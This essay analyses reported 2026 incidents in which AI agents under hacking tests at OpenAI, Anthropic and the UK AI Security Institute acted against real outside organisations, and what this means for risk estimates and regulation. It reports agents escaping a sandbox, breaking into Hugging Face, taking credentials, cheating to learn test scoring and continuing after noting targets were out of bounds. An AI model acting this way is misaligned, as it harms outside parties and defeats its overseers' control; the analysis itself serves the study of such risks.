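Bengio and colleagues wrote in their February 2026 report that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Within six months, two leading companies and a government institute each disclosed that AI agents being tested had acted against real outside organisations without permission.

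The largest incident was at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking abilities in July, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped this environment, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform stores AI models and datasets. They obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material to a public page. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected.

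*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, most often to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even so, an agent can cause harm that nobody ordered without wanting to, just as a program that picks strawberries could.

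OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own past tests, and it found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the outside firms that supplied the test environments had set them up wrongly. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of whether agents respect limits than OpenAI's case, where some agents noted in their written reasoning that the target was probably out of bounds and carried on.

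On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet a total of 19 times. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no real-world harm.

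Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while the institute's 10 in 122 is about one in 12. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whereas the institute counted attempts at a hacking exercise in which such behaviour had already appeared, so the gap does not mean that the institute's agents were 2,000 times as dangerous. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute used versions of the models that customers can't buy, and that it asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". Neither figure estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

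### What the incidents changed

Autonomous-agent risk had been the standard example of a harm with no documented cases of real importance. After July 2026 some of it was as near as a harm can be, and the evidence came from the organisations responsible. But "autonomous-agent risk" covers everything from a stolen password to the death of everyone alive, and the incidents tell us much more about one end of that range than about the other:

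| | Unauthorised intrusions by agents | A catastrophe caused by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Already happening | Date still disputed |
| Evidence | Reports by two companies and a government institute | Argument, forecasts and now some smaller cases |
| Probability | Certain, because it has happened | Higher than before, by a disputed amount |
| Severity | Some data and credentials taken | No new information |

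Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe should rise because agents did several things that the theory of rogue AI predicts. They pursued a goal past the limits people had set, and they gained access and worked together without permission. How far estimates should rise depends, as with El Louadi's missing evidence, on how likely such incidents were anyway. Someone who expected careless testing to lead to such break-ins regardless of the long-term danger has little reason to change their estimate.

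The incidents show nothing about how many people an agent could kill. The agents ran on computers the testers controlled, and OpenAI could stop them once it knew what was happening. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and writes that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". By Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, control was never lost, because there was always a clear way to regain it.

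The tests were also unusually permissive, because OpenAI had not applied the protections that its customers' versions have. It later found that the instructions and software ChatGPT uses could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same kind of test. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about the research models that companies run internally, which get the newest abilities first.

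In June 2026, a ranking of AI risks by documentation alone would have put a harm with court records, such as inflated rents, well above agents that attack companies. By August there were official reports about the agents too, so the ranking would have had to change. But the danger had not suddenly grown in July. OpenAI's agents had been evading restrictions since May, and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations before anyone knew about it. Those break-ins had been missing from the record only because nobody had looked for them until Anthropic did.

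The incidents also made the opposite mistake easier. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents is vivid, and people who remember it may judge a takeover more likely than the evidence supports. The incidents seem to have done much less damage so far than rent-setting software, which may have cost American renters $3.8 billion in one year. If agents now deserve a higher priority, it must be because of what the incidents suggest about later, more capable systems.

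The 2026 incidents also bear on the arguments about timing and thresholds. Newsom had feared that small, specialised models would be the dangerous ones, but OpenAI's case involved large, general models from a leading company, the kind SB 1047 was meant to cover. This is weak evidence against him, since leading companies also do much of the testing, and OpenAI expects other companies' models, including freely available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. A duty to be able to switch models off would not have helped much, because OpenAI could already do that but had difficulty finding out in time that it needed to.

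The summer's events gave the checkpoint idea mixed support. After the warning, OpenAI paused one kind of training for the models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, so a leading company did stop when it saw a red flag. But these were not the flags that Richards and colleagues had listed, and OpenAI was slow to see them. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the company did not understand what was going on until 20 July. Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack four days earlier. This supports the case for resilience, because the victim's defences raised the alarm before the developer's did, although only after agents had gained wide access.

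Preparing a defense against this particular harm would have taken little time, because OpenAI already had software that monitors what models write as they reason. The company later found that the software would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had not been running the software on these tests. Waiting for a warning is far safer when a remedy already exists than when researchers would have to invent one after the warning came.

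### How much was commercial pressure

If OpenAI left its monitoring off because it was rushing to beat competitors, the incident is partly a case of corporate-amplification harm, and Chiang's suspicion about the root of the agent risk looks more plausible. Some of the evidence fits that account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Agents overloaded an internal service and shut it down on 4 July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt it within days, and the tests resumed before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI says that its new precautions have come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", which a company in a race would rather avoid. Bengio and colleagues list pressure to put speed before risk management among the main obstacles to making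 AI safe.

But none of these accounts shows that anyone at OpenAI decided to skip a safeguard to save time or money. The company's explanation is that one team's observations did not reach the people responsible for the response, which also happens in organisations with no competitors. Outsiders have not settled whether anyone made such a decision. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but under their agreement with the company, their inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or of its own investigation.

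The British case is the best evidence that commercial pressure doesn't fully explain the incidents. The AI Security Institute is a government body that works on safety and has no product to sell, yet agents it was testing also acted against outsiders. One could object that Anthropic and OpenAI built the models, and that competition shaped how they trained them. OpenAI found that, during training, the model mainly responsible for its own incident tried more often to cheat by probing the surrounding systems, and that the training then rewarded these attempts. A company with more time might have caught this, or might not have known how to prevent it.

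So the incidents make the two families harder to separate, but the distinction still holds. Nobody ordered the attacks, so they are autonomous-agent harm by definition. But some of the conditions that allowed them were ordinary management failures, which stricter rules for companies could reduce. To estimate how much such rules would achieve, an investigator would need the records that METR and Redwood did not examine, above all any that show who decided to run these tests without the monitoring, and why.
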